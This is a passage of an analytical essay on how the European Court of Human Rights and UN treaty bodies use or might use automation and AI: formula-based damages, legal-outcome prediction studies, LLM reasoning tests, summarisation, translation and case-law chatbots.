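The Court does not explain how it calculates compensation for suffering. *Non-pecuniary damages before the European Court of Human Rights* (Fikfak, 2020), a study of awards between 2003 and 2015, found strong signs that the Court used detailed internal tables. The Court had refused to publish them because this would limit its discretion and cause disputes about the sums people could expect.

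Readers can work out part of the scale from the judgments. The European Court of Human Rights' *Teplyakov and Others v. Ukraine* (2025) covers 16 applications by 15 prisoners. Its reasoning consists of a few standard paragraphs citing earlier cases, including leading judgments against Ukraine from 2006 and 2020. A table at the end gives the individual facts. Eight of the prisoners received an award only for their detention conditions and the lack of a remedy in Ukraine. Six of those awards appear here beside the results of an invented formula, not the Court's own, that gives €1,000 plus €160 for each month, up to €7,500.

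| Time in poor conditions | Space per prisoner | Court's award | Invented formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 4 months 13 days | 2.5–2.6 m² | €5,600 | €5,550 |
| 2 years 8 months | 3.7 m² | €6,100 | €6,120 |
| 3 years 3 months 8 days | 3.5 m² | €7,300 | €7,280 |
| 3 years 9 months 9 days | under 2.5 m² | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| 8 years 24 days | 3.5–4 m² | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| 12 years | 3.3 m² | €7,500 | €7,500 |

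The other two prisoners, held for more than ten and eleven years, also received €7,500. Using only the length of detention, the formula comes within about €50 of all eight awards. Space can determine whether there is a violation, but it does not seem to have affected these sums. For Andrei's eight months, the formula gives €1,000 + 8 × €160 = €2,280. This is only a rough guess, because all eight prisoners were held for at least two years and the scale for his country may be different.

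A formula like this treats people in the same position alike. Two men in the Ukrainian judgment had been held in Zhytomyr on the same dates, and each received €9,800, which included compensation for slow criminal proceedings. One of them had also complained about poor lighting, but this made no difference to the sum. Fikfak also found no correlation between what applicants claimed and what they received, whereas judges and juries in ordinary damages cases often give more to those who demand more.

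Suppose Andrei has asthma, and the smoke in his cell has put him in hospital twice. The table in the Ukrainian case has a column for complaints, which often includes "passive smoking", but no column for illness. Under the formula, he would still receive €2,280, the same as a healthy cellmate.

Andrei may also have received €1,500 from a national court for the same eight months. The table has no column for that either, so the formula still gives him €2,280. Under Article 41 of the Convention, the Court awards compensation if national law allows only partial reparation. If €1,500 was enough, Andrei may no longer count as a victim and should receive nothing more. If it was too little, he should perhaps receive the remaining €780.

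The government has a good reason to point out the earlier payment, and a developer could easily add a field that subtracts it. Andrei's asthma is harder to deal with. His lawyer has to mention it, because the government will not, and then somebody has to decide whether the cell made it worse and how much compensation he should get for that.

### Equal awards and individual harm

The objection to automatic awards is that they compensate people for time in a bad prison without considering how it affected them. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, whom Fikfak quotes, thought that compensation must be individual and that flat or fixed daily rates were therefore inadmissible. The maximum award in the Ukrainian case gives this objection some support, because the man held for 12 years received about €52 a month, while the man held for three years and nine months received about €166. There may be a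 good reason for the maximum, but the judgment does not give one.

However, even before the modules covered so many cases, judges did not adjust awards to individual harm. Fikfak examined 1,128 people whose rights under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, had been violated. The 225 whom the Court had described as vulnerable, for instance because of age or serious illness, did not receive significantly more than the others. Neither did people who had developed a chronic condition in prison or suffered a permanent injury. Facts about the victim explained at most 5% of the variation in awards. Fikfak suggests that the Court may take vulnerability into account earlier, when it decides whether the treatment was severe enough to be a violation.

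On these figures, the module probably does not deprive Andrei of money that a human would have given him for his asthma. A formula can take more account of individual differences than the practice it replaces. Fikfak describes *Taggatidis*, a Greek prison case in which the Court gave each of 47 prisoners €10,000, although some had spent over 11 years there and others only a few months. Around the same time, two judges in another case criticised their colleagues for ignoring how badly each applicant had been hurt. A year later, the Court began to set different sums for different lengths of detention.

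That change also shows that automation might make unfair sums harder to notice. The two judges could compare the sums with the injuries because both were in the case before them. If a module had left the injuries out of the draft, nobody reading it would have seen that the sums were unfair. But once judges have decided that illness should count, software can apply the new rule to every later case, while the judges in five Sections might take years to adopt it.

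The formula is also faster. A prisoner may prefer €2,280 now to waiting three more years for a careful assessment of his asthma. At the Council of Europe meeting, Fikfak described the use of spreadsheets to calculate damages as generally uncontroversial. This seems right for calculations that a lawyer can check against the file, but less obviously so when nobody has asked whether the file contains something the spreadsheet leaves out.

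The risk of misclassifying a complaint is therefore a more serious objection than the risk of awarding an imprecise sum. Two of the prisoners in the Ukrainian case also complained "under various Articles of the Convention". The European Court of Human Rights rejected these complaints in a single paragraph, without identifying them, because they did not meet the admissibility conditions or disclosed no appearance of a violation. The complaints may well have been hopeless. But if a lawyer had put Andrei's beating in that category, the judgment would have looked the same, and he would have received €2,280 for the cell and no explanation about the guards.

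### Where human judgment enters

Judges decide in advance, in the leading case, what counts as an overcrowded cell and what evidence the government must produce, and they are responsible for the scale of awards. After that, the most important decision in Andrei's case is the Registry lawyer's conclusion that his complaint is repetitive. The software can calculate the award and draft the judgment from the lawyer's entries, but it cannot detect important omissions in them.

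The committee must then be satisfied that each case belongs in the group, because Article 28 allows three judges to decide a case on the merits only if settled case law answers the question it raises. In the Ukrainian judgment, the Court says it examined all the material submitted to it and found nothing to justify a different conclusion. That sentence is standard text, so it is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular file for facts that would justify a different one.

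The judges themselves decided, even if years ago, that these conditions violate the Convention, and applying a rule to the thousandth case need not take as long as making it. But if they see only the draft and its table, they merely ratify the lawyer's view that a particular applicant fits the rule.

This may be acceptable for an ordinary overcrowding complaint. The judges could still affect the outcome if the lawyer had to tell them about anything unusual in each file, including illness, earlier payments and every complaint marked for rejection. They could then read three files out of forty properly instead of glancing at all forty. It would also help to know how often committees change a generated draft or send a case to a Chamber, although a low number could mean either that the lawyers are careful or that the judges aren't checking their work closely.

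### Ending individual examination

On one occasion, the Court stopped deciding such cases altogether. In its 2009 pilot judgment in *Ivanov v. Ukraine*, it told Ukraine to deal with its authorities' failure to obey domestic court rulings, such as orders to pay pensions or wages. Ukraine did not solve the problem and the complaints kept coming. In *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (2017), the Grand Chamber struck out five applications together with 12,143 similar ones. It sent them all to the Committee of Ministers, which was already supervising Ukraine's response to the pilot judgment.

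The majority of ten judges reasoned that the Court had fulfilled its role by identifying the violation and the measures needed. They believed further judgments would add nothing to the law and would turn the Court into an office for paying compensation. The seven dissenting judges regarded the ruling as judicial policy rather than the interpretation of human rights, and objected that it left the applicants without an individual decision.

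At the Council of Europe meeting in May 2026, Bakırcı suggested that the Court might revisit this approach. He asked whether processing thousands of follow-up cases served applicants or the Convention system once the Court had ruled on the problem and indicated the general measures required. He called this "a question worthy of reflection" and did not propose a specific rule. He also mentioned *Zorica Jovanović v. Serbia*, in which the Court took the milder option of putting similar complaints on hold while the government prepared a solution.

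The argument about resources is serious. Committees disposed of 9,889 applications in 2025, according to the annual report of the European Court of Human Rights, and at that pace they would need more than four years to clear the committee cases now pending. But automation has weakened the argument, because at their 2024 rate the modules would take little more than a year to process the 12,000 applications in *Burmych*.

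The results in Ukraine are not very encouraging either. Bakırcı still named Ukraine first among the 12 states with complaints about unenforced court decisions. The war has made reform much harder since 2022, so this does not prove that the approach would fail elsewhere. But a government that can expect the Court to strike out the remaining cases no longer has to pay for each one, so it has less reason to reform quickly.

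Andrei would lose more under *Burmych* than through automation. Under the fast-track procedure he may lose individual attention and any compensation for his asthma, but he still receives a binding judgment that his state violated his rights, and the state has to pay him €2,280 within three months or owe interest. Under *Burmych* the Strasbourg court gives him neither a judgment nor an award, and he depends on whatever scheme his government eventually creates. Building enough cells would help other prisoners more than any number of awards, but Andrei would probably have been released by then.

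If the Registry had misfiled his complaint about the beating, he could lose it under *Burmych* or before a committee. *Burmych* would be slightly better for him in this respect, because the Court can restore an application it has struck out, whereas a committee's rejection is final.

The difference between a judgment and a strike-out matters most when applicants need something other than money. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber found violations in a teacher's conviction for membership of a terrorist organisation, which rested decisively on his use of a messaging app. The Court disposed of more than 4,000 related cases in 2025. Under Turkish law, a convicted person can ask for a new trial if a Strasbourg judgment finds a violation. A generated judgment that lists the applicant's name in a table can support that request, but an applicant whose case the Court had struck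 out would have no such judgment to rely on.

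## Deciding whether a state violated a treaty

Andrei's complaint about the beating has reached a Chamber. The seven judges must establish whether the guards beat him and whether the prosecutor should have investigated, and then decide whether the state violated the Convention. In slides for the Council of Europe meeting, Spoenle reports very little sign of European courts using software to predict outcomes. But researchers have spent ten years building programs that try to predict the Strasbourg Court's rulings, and some now ask language models to reason as judges do. The Registry is closer to using tools that summarise, translate or look up information, which can influence a ruling without recommending one.

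### How a program predicts a ruling

Researchers take judgments that the Court has already delivered and keep part of each text, usually the description of the facts, without the ruling. The program uses this text to label a case as either a violation or no violation of a particular article. It learns from some of the cases and then labels others. Its accuracy is the share of these labels that match the Court's decisions.

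Early programs counted words and short phrases and gave each one a weight. A simple version calculates

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is the number of times a word appears, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until they separate the two groups of cases as well as possible. If *s* is above zero, the program predicts a violation.

Suppose *b* is −1 and the program has learned weights of +0.5 for "injury", +0.2 for "ordered" and −0.4 for "dismissed". If the description of Andrei's case contains "injury" three times and the other two words once each, *s* is −1 + 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the program predicts a violation. If the drafter had written "wound" instead of "injury", *s* would be −1.2 and the program would predict no violation, although the guards' actions would have been the same.

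Neural networks can take word order and context into account, so synonyms are less likely to cause errors. Researchers can use a large language model without training it on labelled cases. They give the model the facts of a case, ask whether there was a violation and compare its answer with the Court's.

### Prediction studies from 2016 to 2021

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras led the best-known study. His team used 584 judgments on Articles 3, 6 and 8 of the Convention, which cover ill-treatment, fair trials and private life. The Court had found a violation in half of these judgments. The program weighed words and phrases much as in the example above and was right in 79% of cases on average, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

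*The Judge Variable* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that other researchers soon questioned the result because the sample was small and the study was hard to reproduce, and that similar methods were less accurate on larger collections of cases.

In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling tested a program on cases under nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right about 75% of the time when they mixed cases from different years. Its average accuracy dropped to between 58% and 68% when they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones. The second test is fairer, because a court that used such a program could train it only on past cases.

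They also gave a program only the surnames of the judges in each case, and it was still right 65% of the time. The judge from the state concerned normally sits in the Chamber, so the names indicate which state it is, and they also indicate roughly the year. The result may therefore have nothing to do with some judges being lenient towards governments. But a program can evidently do fairly well without any information about what happened to the applicant.

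In 2019 Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras applied neural networks to about 11,000 cases and reported scores of up to 82%. Later studies used 20,000 cases and transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but *The Judge Variable* describes their results as more modest. These percentages can't be used to rank the studies, because the studies covered different treaty articles and used data with different proportions of violations. Researchers have also extended the work to compensation, and *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting awards.

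### Why a high score may not be foresight

Most of these programs read descriptions of the facts that the Court wrote for the judgment, when the result was already known or at least taking shape. The drafter selects the facts that the reasoning will need. If the Court is going to criticise the prosecutor for never questioning the guards, the description will probably mention that nobody questioned them. Andrei may have written on his application form only that the prosecutor "did nothing". A program that reads the judgment therefore relies on work that the Court would not yet have done when it wanted a prediction.

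Medvedeva and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2021 by using the documents that the Registry writes when it notifies the government of a pending case. Their programs did worse on these than on finished judgments. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) relates this result to similar problems in British employment cases. Even the Registry's documents are more orderly than an application form, since a Registry lawyer has read the file and picked out the issues.

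Some words in the 2016 study may have revealed the outcome more directly. Fikfak found "damage", "compensation" and "pecuniary" among the terms that best predicted a violation of Article 3. She thought these words would rarely appear in a judgment that found no violation, since the Court would have nothing to compensate. They might also come from the history of the case, if the applicant had sued for damages in a domestic court, but either way they do not describe the ill-treatment.

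Another term on the list was "Ukraine". Fikfak checked this against all 2,868 cases in the Court's database that invoked Article 3. The Court had found a violation in 87% of the cases against Ukraine, 90% of those against Russia and 94% of those against Romania. She suspected the researchers' sample contained too many Ukrainian cases. Suppose a sample of 250 cases included 20 against Ukraine, 17 of which ended in a violation, and only two against Romania. The program would learn to associate Ukraine with violations and learn almost nothing about Romania, even though Romania loses more often.

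A larger sample could correct the percentages, but the state's name would still not be a good reason for a ruling. If Romania has lost 94% of its Article 3 cases, that does not show whether its guards beat a particular prisoner. Fikfak also warned that training a program on the complete case law would disadvantage states that often lose. She pointed out that the Court repeats whole paragraphs in cases against the same state, so a program may only be recognising the standard text.

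One response is to train programs to ignore such cues. Santosh T.Y.S.S. and colleagues did this in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022). With help from legal experts, they identified information that predicted the outcome but had no legal relevance, and adjusted the training so that the program relied on it less. The passages that influenced its predictions then more closely matched those that experts considered important. The method works only for cues that someone has identified.

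The balance of the sample also affects what a score means. Aletras's team had a good reason for using equal numbers of violations and non-violations, because otherwise a program could score well by always predicting a violation. But the Court's real cases are not balanced. Suppose that a program is right about 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations, and that the Court uses it on 1,000 cases, of which 900 involve a violation:

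| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Program predicts a violation** | 711 | 21 |
| **Program predicts no violation** | 189 | 79 |

The program is still right in 79% of cases, but always answering "violation" would be right in 90%. When the program predicts no violation, it is wrong in 189 of 268 cases, or about seven times out of ten. It does find most of the cases without a violation, while always answering "violation" would find none. But a judge who knew only that the program was "79% accurate" would trust its predictions of no violation far too much.

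A language model's training data may also include the judgment it is asked to predict, or news reports about it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes an American appeal in which a model correctly gave the losing party a 0% chance, but all five claims that the researchers extracted from its answer described the court's decision. With methods designed to keep out later information, the estimate was 15%. Legal cases showed less of this leakage on average than the study's other tasks, because the models could usually rely on precedents and earlier stages of the case. The leakage was severe only in some cases, so an average can hide it.

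### A recent language model on freedom of expression

The newest test of a language model on Strasbourg cases is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had noticed in early experiments that models memorised cases, especially famous ones. They tried to avoid this by using 30 judgments on freedom of expression that the Court had published since April 2025. Even so, about half of the 30 could have been in the training data of the model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

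The researchers gave the model the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, about 5,000 words on average, and asked it to write an assessment and say whether there had been a violation. One version of the instructions gave little guidance. Another listed the Court's four steps for these cases: whether the state interfered with freedom of expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. A third had the model first work out the steps from the Court's guide to the case law.

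The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases in the main results, so always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. The model was also right 77% of the time with either form of detailed guidance, and 82% without it, a difference of one case. It tended to predict a violation, and Raina and colleagues conclude that its accuracy mostly reflected how common violations were.

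This small study tested one model on one article, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so it cannot show that language models are incapable of prediction. But the model had advantages it would not have in a pending case. The facts came from the finished judgment, and the researchers supplied a list of the precedents the Court had cited. Choosing relevant precedents is a large part of a lawyer's work, and the list may hint at the result.

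If a court used such a model, its tendency to give the most common answer would cause different errors at different stages. Applicants win in most published judgments, so the model would tend to rule for them, and might wrongly rule against a state that had good reason to restrict a publication. When screening new applications, most of which fail, the same tendency would lead it to reject good ones. Published judgments would also be poor training material for screening, because they leave out nearly all the complaints that single judges have rejected.

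### Predicting a ruling and justifying it

A program can predict a ruling correctly without being able to justify it, which requires explaining why the law and the evidence lead to that result. Someone who guessed "violation" in every case would usually be right, but could not tell the government what it had done wrong. The Court needs a justification because a state has to know what to change and the losing side is entitled to reasons.

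Raina and colleagues measured the thoroughness of the model's assessments separately from the accuracy of its predictions. Three law students trained in the Court's case law compared the assessments with the Court's own and rated how thoroughly the model had dealt with each step, on a scale from 1 to 5. The expert's instructions raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not make the predictions more accurate. Across all the rated answers, those that agreed with the Court's result averaged 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those that did not. The ratings therefore gave almost no indication of whether the model agreed with the Court, although there were so few wrong predictions that the study could have missed a modest link.

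In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies from a prisoner. With the expert's instructions, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that withholding them was unlawful. If it was unlawful, there was a violation and the remaining steps did not matter. But the model continued to the next step without deciding whether it was unlawful. It also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's view, which the Constitutional Court had overturned.

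The Strasbourg Court treated the measure as lawful because neither side disputed this. The model had not been given that fact, so the evaluation was unfair on that point. However, although the model mentioned the right legal test, it also missed the practical argument that decided the case, which was that someone can hide a message in a pile of photocopies much more easily than in a published book, and prison staff could not reasonably check every page.

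It never invented a paragraph number when citing the facts, and it found most of the paragraphs the Court had relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13. A Registry lawyer could use such an answer as a list of passages to read, but it would be less helpful for deciding which ones mattered.

A good written justification may also fail to explain how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 did a large amount of internal reasoning that OpenAI does not disclose, and Raina and colleagues warn that the reasons it gave may not be the ones that produced the result. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, so they reject proposals to let the models interpret contracts and statutes or write opinions for judges. A judge who decides first and looks for reasons afterwards may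 also give reasons that did not produce the decision. But the other judges in a Chamber can ask that judge what would change their mind, and they have to sign the judgment or explain their disagreement.

The Court could not easily solve this by having one model check another. Raina and colleagues asked three other models to grade the assessments. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their grades matched the students' average only weakly. The models may have agreed because they miss the same things.

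### A war-crimes appeal before a language model

Another way to test a model is to give it the same case as human judges and compare what influences their decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a model an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had conducted with 31 American federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn had created four versions of the appeal by varying whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, although his character and background were legally irrelevant.

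The human judges were influenced more by how sympathetic the defendant seemed than by precedent. The decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, much like those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that they had another language model draft and then lightly edited, GPT-4o still treated the sympathetic details as legally irrelevant.

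The result can show either how fallible human judges are or how wise, according to a newspaper column partly reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes their view that the ability to depart from rules is one of a judge's strengths. They argue that experienced judges are probably better at judging than students, so the model's resemblance to the students counts against it. But this assumes that the judges' experience explains why they decided differently from the students. A judge can be better than a student in most respects and still be wrong to let a likeable defendant off.

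In Strasbourg, whether a model should ignore sympathy would depend on the facts behind it. Article 3 protects everyone absolutely, including people convicted of terrorism, so if guards had beaten a prisoner whom the judges despised, a model that ignored his character would be an improvement. But the Court considers a victim's age and health when it decides whether treatment was severe enough to violate Article 3. If Andrei were 17 or seriously ill, a model that dismissed this as an appeal to emotion would make a legal mistake. The war-crimes experiment did not test whether GPT-4o could distinguish legally relevant sympathetic facts from irrelevant ones.

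University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described later work. In one experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is better evidence for using models than the war-crimes appeal, because the question had a correct answer that did not depend on anyone's sense of justice.

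Other studies have found models much less consistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that their legal interpretations were unstable and differed from human judgments. A speaker at a discussion reported by Harvard Law School described more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which had produced arbitrary answers that changed over time. The findings may be compatible, because a model can apply a clear rule reliably and still give unstable answers about what an unclear word means. Deciding when a state has done enough to protect someone, or whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, is closer to interpreting an unclear word.

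### Following precedent in a court that changes its law

Posner also described a "paradox of the official story". Models learn from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of legal rules, but not from the discussions and pressures behind those decisions. A model might therefore write a convincing judgment without learning how judges decide that an old rule no longer works. The Strasbourg court deliberates in secret, so a model would have only the judgments and the separate opinions of judges who disagreed or had something to add.

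This matters most when the Court is about to change its case law. In *Bouyid v. Belgium*, two brothers complained that police officers had slapped them at a police station. A Chamber decided in 2013 that a slap was not serious enough to violate Article 3. In 2015 the Grand Chamber disagreed, reasoning that police offend human dignity whenever they use force that the person's conduct has not made strictly necessary. A model that followed the earlier cases would probably have reached the same result as the Chamber.

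The model can't fairly be blamed for this, because the human judges in the Chamber had reached the same result. The Court corrected itself because the brothers requested a referral and other judges re-examined the question. If the Grand Chamber had relied on a similar model, or on a draft written by the model, its examination would have been less independent of the first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares judges to language models, because past decisions constrain both, and discusses what should happen if several answers are plausible and the best one is not the closest fit with precedent. A developer can tell a model to depart from precedent more often, but someone still has to decide when it should do so.

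A model that strictly follows precedent could be useful in a more limited way, by drafting the strongest argument that existing cases require a finding of no violation. The judges could then explain why they accepted or rejected the argument. If they rejected it, they would at least know that they were changing the law. But they would also have to ask for the opposite argument, preferably after forming a first view of their own. Otherwise the draft would work as a prediction, which Fikfak and Helfer oppose even when judges make the final decision.

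An accuracy score also penalizes a model equally for getting the facts wrong and for correctly applying the old law just before the Court changed it. A court that wanted to maximize its model's score would have a reason not to change its law.

### Summaries and machine translation

The Registry plans to use software to translate and summarise applications, not to predict violations. Applicants could complete the planned online form in their own language, and a Registry lawyer would check the translation and summary against the file. A thorough check should remove most errors before the case reaches the judges, but it would also reduce the time the software saves.

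At the merits stage, everyone knows that Andrei says guards beat him, so a summary is unlikely to leave out the whole allegation, but a smaller omission can still be decisive. Suppose the government says he fell down the stairs on 12 May, but the prison infirmary recorded his bruises on 11 May. The summary reads: "The infirmary recorded bruising to the applicant's back. The government attributes this to a fall." Both sentences are accurate, so a test for invented facts would find no errors. But the summary omits the dates, which show that the government's explanation cannot be true.

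The omission could change which side has to prove its case. When someone is injured in custody, the Court expects the authorities to explain the injury convincingly and may hold them responsible if they cannot, a principle it applied in *Bouyid*. Given the dates, the government's explanation fails and Andrei should win, but judges who don't see them may see an ordinary dispute between a prisoner and his guards, with a plausible innocent explanation.

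Translation can have similar effects. Fikfak noted in her written presentation that tools such as DeepL often dull the emotional language common in human rights complaints. Andrei might write that the guards "worked him over", and a program might translate this as "handled him roughly". She also cited Satterthwaite's warning that language models often have too little training material in smaller languages. As Fikfak pointed out, the facts often determine the result more than legal interpretation does, so a poor translation of the application can do as much harm as a legal mistake.

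A Registry lawyer who knows the applicant's language can compare the two versions, but most of the judges on a Chamber probably cannot. They depend more on a translation than on a summary, because they could check a summary against the original if the original were in English or French. The Court still uses older translation systems alongside the neural software. Ryngielewicz said that a qualified translator remained indispensable, partly because an inaccurate translation of a judgment could affect discussions in the Committee of Ministers. He was mainly concerned with the texts that leave the Court, but the applicant's account deserves the same care. The government may correct a mistake in a published judgment, but Andrei might never see how the software had translated his form.

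### The procedural chatbot and the case-law chatbot

The Registry is testing a chatbot that searches its many internal documents about procedure. Ryngielewicz expects it to give reliable answers eventually and to make the manuals more consistent. A lawyer might ask it which letter to send after a government misses a deadline. A wrong answer could harm an applicant, but the correct answer is normally in a manual, and colleagues would often notice the mistake.

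Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting about a different plan, for a chatbot like ChatGPT that would use the Court's case law to answer legal questions from Registry lawyers and judges. Ryngielewicz's list of the Court's current uses of AI does not include this second chatbot. But the Case Processing Gateway will also give lawyers information on the current case law while they draft, so the Registry clearly wants to link research and drafting more closely.

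Fikfak worried that the Court has too few cases on some subjects. It has issued tens of thousands of judgments, but only a handful on slavery and forced labour, for example. She thought a chatbot would invent answers more often on such subjects because it would have little to draw on. She also worried that it might give a formal statement of the law and hide the facts that explained the outcome.

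A chatbot might correctly summarize *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the Grand Chamber's leading judgment on prison space, as holding that less than 3 m² per prisoner creates a strong presumption of a violation. A lawyer who read only that summary might apply the presumption and forget to ask how long the overcrowding had lasted. The Court found a violation only for a period of 27 consecutive days. It found none for other, shorter periods in which the applicant also had less than 3 m², partly because he could move about outside the cell.

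To show how often legal chatbots make mistakes, Fikfak cited error rates of 17% to 33% for tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, who tested the tools in 2024 and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The publishers have since changed their products, so the range describes the 2024 versions and should not be used to estimate the error rate of a tool the Court might adopt in 2027.

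A more recent comparison by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, was more favourable. In October 2025 it reported that three legal research tools and ChatGPT had each answered about 80% of American legal questions accurately, compared with about 70% for a group of lawyers. The two studies do not show how much any one product has improved, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part in the Vals AI comparison and an inaccurate answer is not always a hallucination. Both studies tested American law, so neither measured how well a chatbot would handle Strasbourg case law, where a judgment may exist only in French and some of the most important principles are in the reasoning of cases about quite different facts.

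Even a fairly low error rate adds up over several questions. If each answer has a 17% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer among five is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. At an error rate of 5%, it is still about 23%. A lawyer can reduce this risk by opening the judgments that the chatbot cites, but this catches false citations more easily than omissions, because the chatbot provides no citation for a relevant case it leaves out.

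The way the program presents its answers could make such checks more likely. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that interface design affects how judges use a language model's output. They discuss opinions by Kevin Newsom, an American appeal judge who consulted language models about the meaning of words, including whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". A case-law chatbot for Strasbourg could show the relevant facts of each judgment beside the legal principle, with cases that went the other way on the same screen. For *Muršić*, the lawyer would then see both the 27 days and the shorter periods.

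Fikfak warned that a flawed decision made with the help of AI could become a precedent for cases against other states, and even for other regional human rights systems. If a chatbot's incomplete answer led a Chamber to misstate the rule on overcrowding, that judgment would enter the database, and the chatbot could later cite it in support of the same mistake.

### Wrong summaries and open recommendations

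Fikfak and Helfer are more willing to accept summaries than predictions. This seems right if the concern is that a program will take over the judges' role, since a summary does not tell the judges how to vote. But summaries may be more likely than predictions to produce a wrong result that nobody notices.

Suppose that a program recommends finding no violation because Andrei got his bruises by falling down the stairs. The judges know that this is a recommendation, and they have the infirmary record in the file, so a judge who compares the dates can show the others that it is wrong. With the faulty summary, they have no recommendation to dispute. All seven judges could debate the case carefully and write excellent reasons, and still rule against Andrei because none of them knew that the bruises came before the fall.

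Summaries could therefore cause more wrong rulings than recommendations, even if fewer of them contained errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program makes wrong recommendations in 100 of 1,000 cases and the judges detect 70 of them, so 30 lead to wrong rulings. If a program instead summarized the same cases and left a decisive fact out of 40 summaries, and the judges noticed only five of the omissions, 35 rulings would be wrong. A court should not compare the two tools by their error rates alone.

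There are two good objections to this. First, registry lawyers already summarise files for judges, and a tired lawyer can also miss dates, while a program might miss fewer. Second, the parties in a Chamber case have several chances to correct an error. Andrei can comment on the government's explanation, his lawyer would almost certainly point out the dates, and if the Chamber still overlooked them, he could ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber.

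The first objection is a reason to test the program against the lawyers' own notes before replacing them. The second is weaker if the same software also summarises the parties' comments, because the software could leave out the dates again. That objection is much stronger when one person has read the original documents. In each Chamber case, the judge rapporteur or the Registry lawyer could read the pages on every disputed fact in full and use the summary only for the parts on which both sides agree.

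Showing the summary to the parties before the judges deliberate would also help. The parties know the file better than anyone at the Court and have good reason to look for omissions that hurt them. Andrei's lawyer would probably notice within a minute that the date of the infirmary record was missing.

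## UN treaty bodies and the human rights courts outside Europe

The main argument for automation at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the large number of complaints it receives. Human rights bodies elsewhere receive far fewer, and at some of them staff have more influence over which complaints go ahead.

### The UN committees' backlog

The UN committees had 1,604 registered complaints pending at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026), a bulletin from the staff who serve them. The committees registered 306 complaints during 2025, and another 616 had passed a first screening but were waiting for further analysis or registration. By comparison, the European Court of Human Rights had 59,800 complaints pending in October 2026.

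Of the registered complaints, 845 were ready for a decision. The committees adopted 210 decisions on complaints in the first half of 2025, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025) to the General Assembly. At that pace they would need two years to decide the 845. But many states pay their UN contributions late, and the UN has run short of cash. It cancelled 40% of the committees' meeting time in 2025 and 43% in 2026, staff told the committees' chairs in June (*Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026, an automatic transcript). The UN Human Rights Committee called the postponement of one of its sessions to March 2026 unprecedented.

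States also cut 18 of the committees' staff posts, or 16%, according to *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by the International Service for Human Rights, Amnesty International and other organisations. The UN's funding formula allows 1.3 hours of meeting time for each registered complaint but does not cover the work before registration, which averages 6.8 hours per complaint. For the 616 complaints in the queue, this earlier work would take about 4,200 hours, or about two and a half years for one person, although staff have already done part of it.

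Software could shorten this work, but the complaints would then join the 845 already waiting for members to decide them. The members work part-time and receive no salary from the UN. At the chairs' meeting, one participant objected to calling their work between sessions voluntary, because employed members take the time from their jobs, which he described as "our employer subsidizing the UN".

### Staff drafts and silent approval

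At the Human Rights Committee, a member who serves as special rapporteur on new communications decides which complaints to register. But UN staff screen the complaints first and can ask for missing information, so the rapporteur depends on their selection.

Staff also prepare the decisions. According to a 2019 opinion piece published by ISHR, they study the facts and the law and draft a proposal, which the committee may accept, modify or reject. The staff work for the UN human rights office rather than the committees, whereas the Strasbourg Registry is part of the Court. If the office introduced a drafting program, committee members could receive drafts without having chosen the program or knowing which passages it had written.

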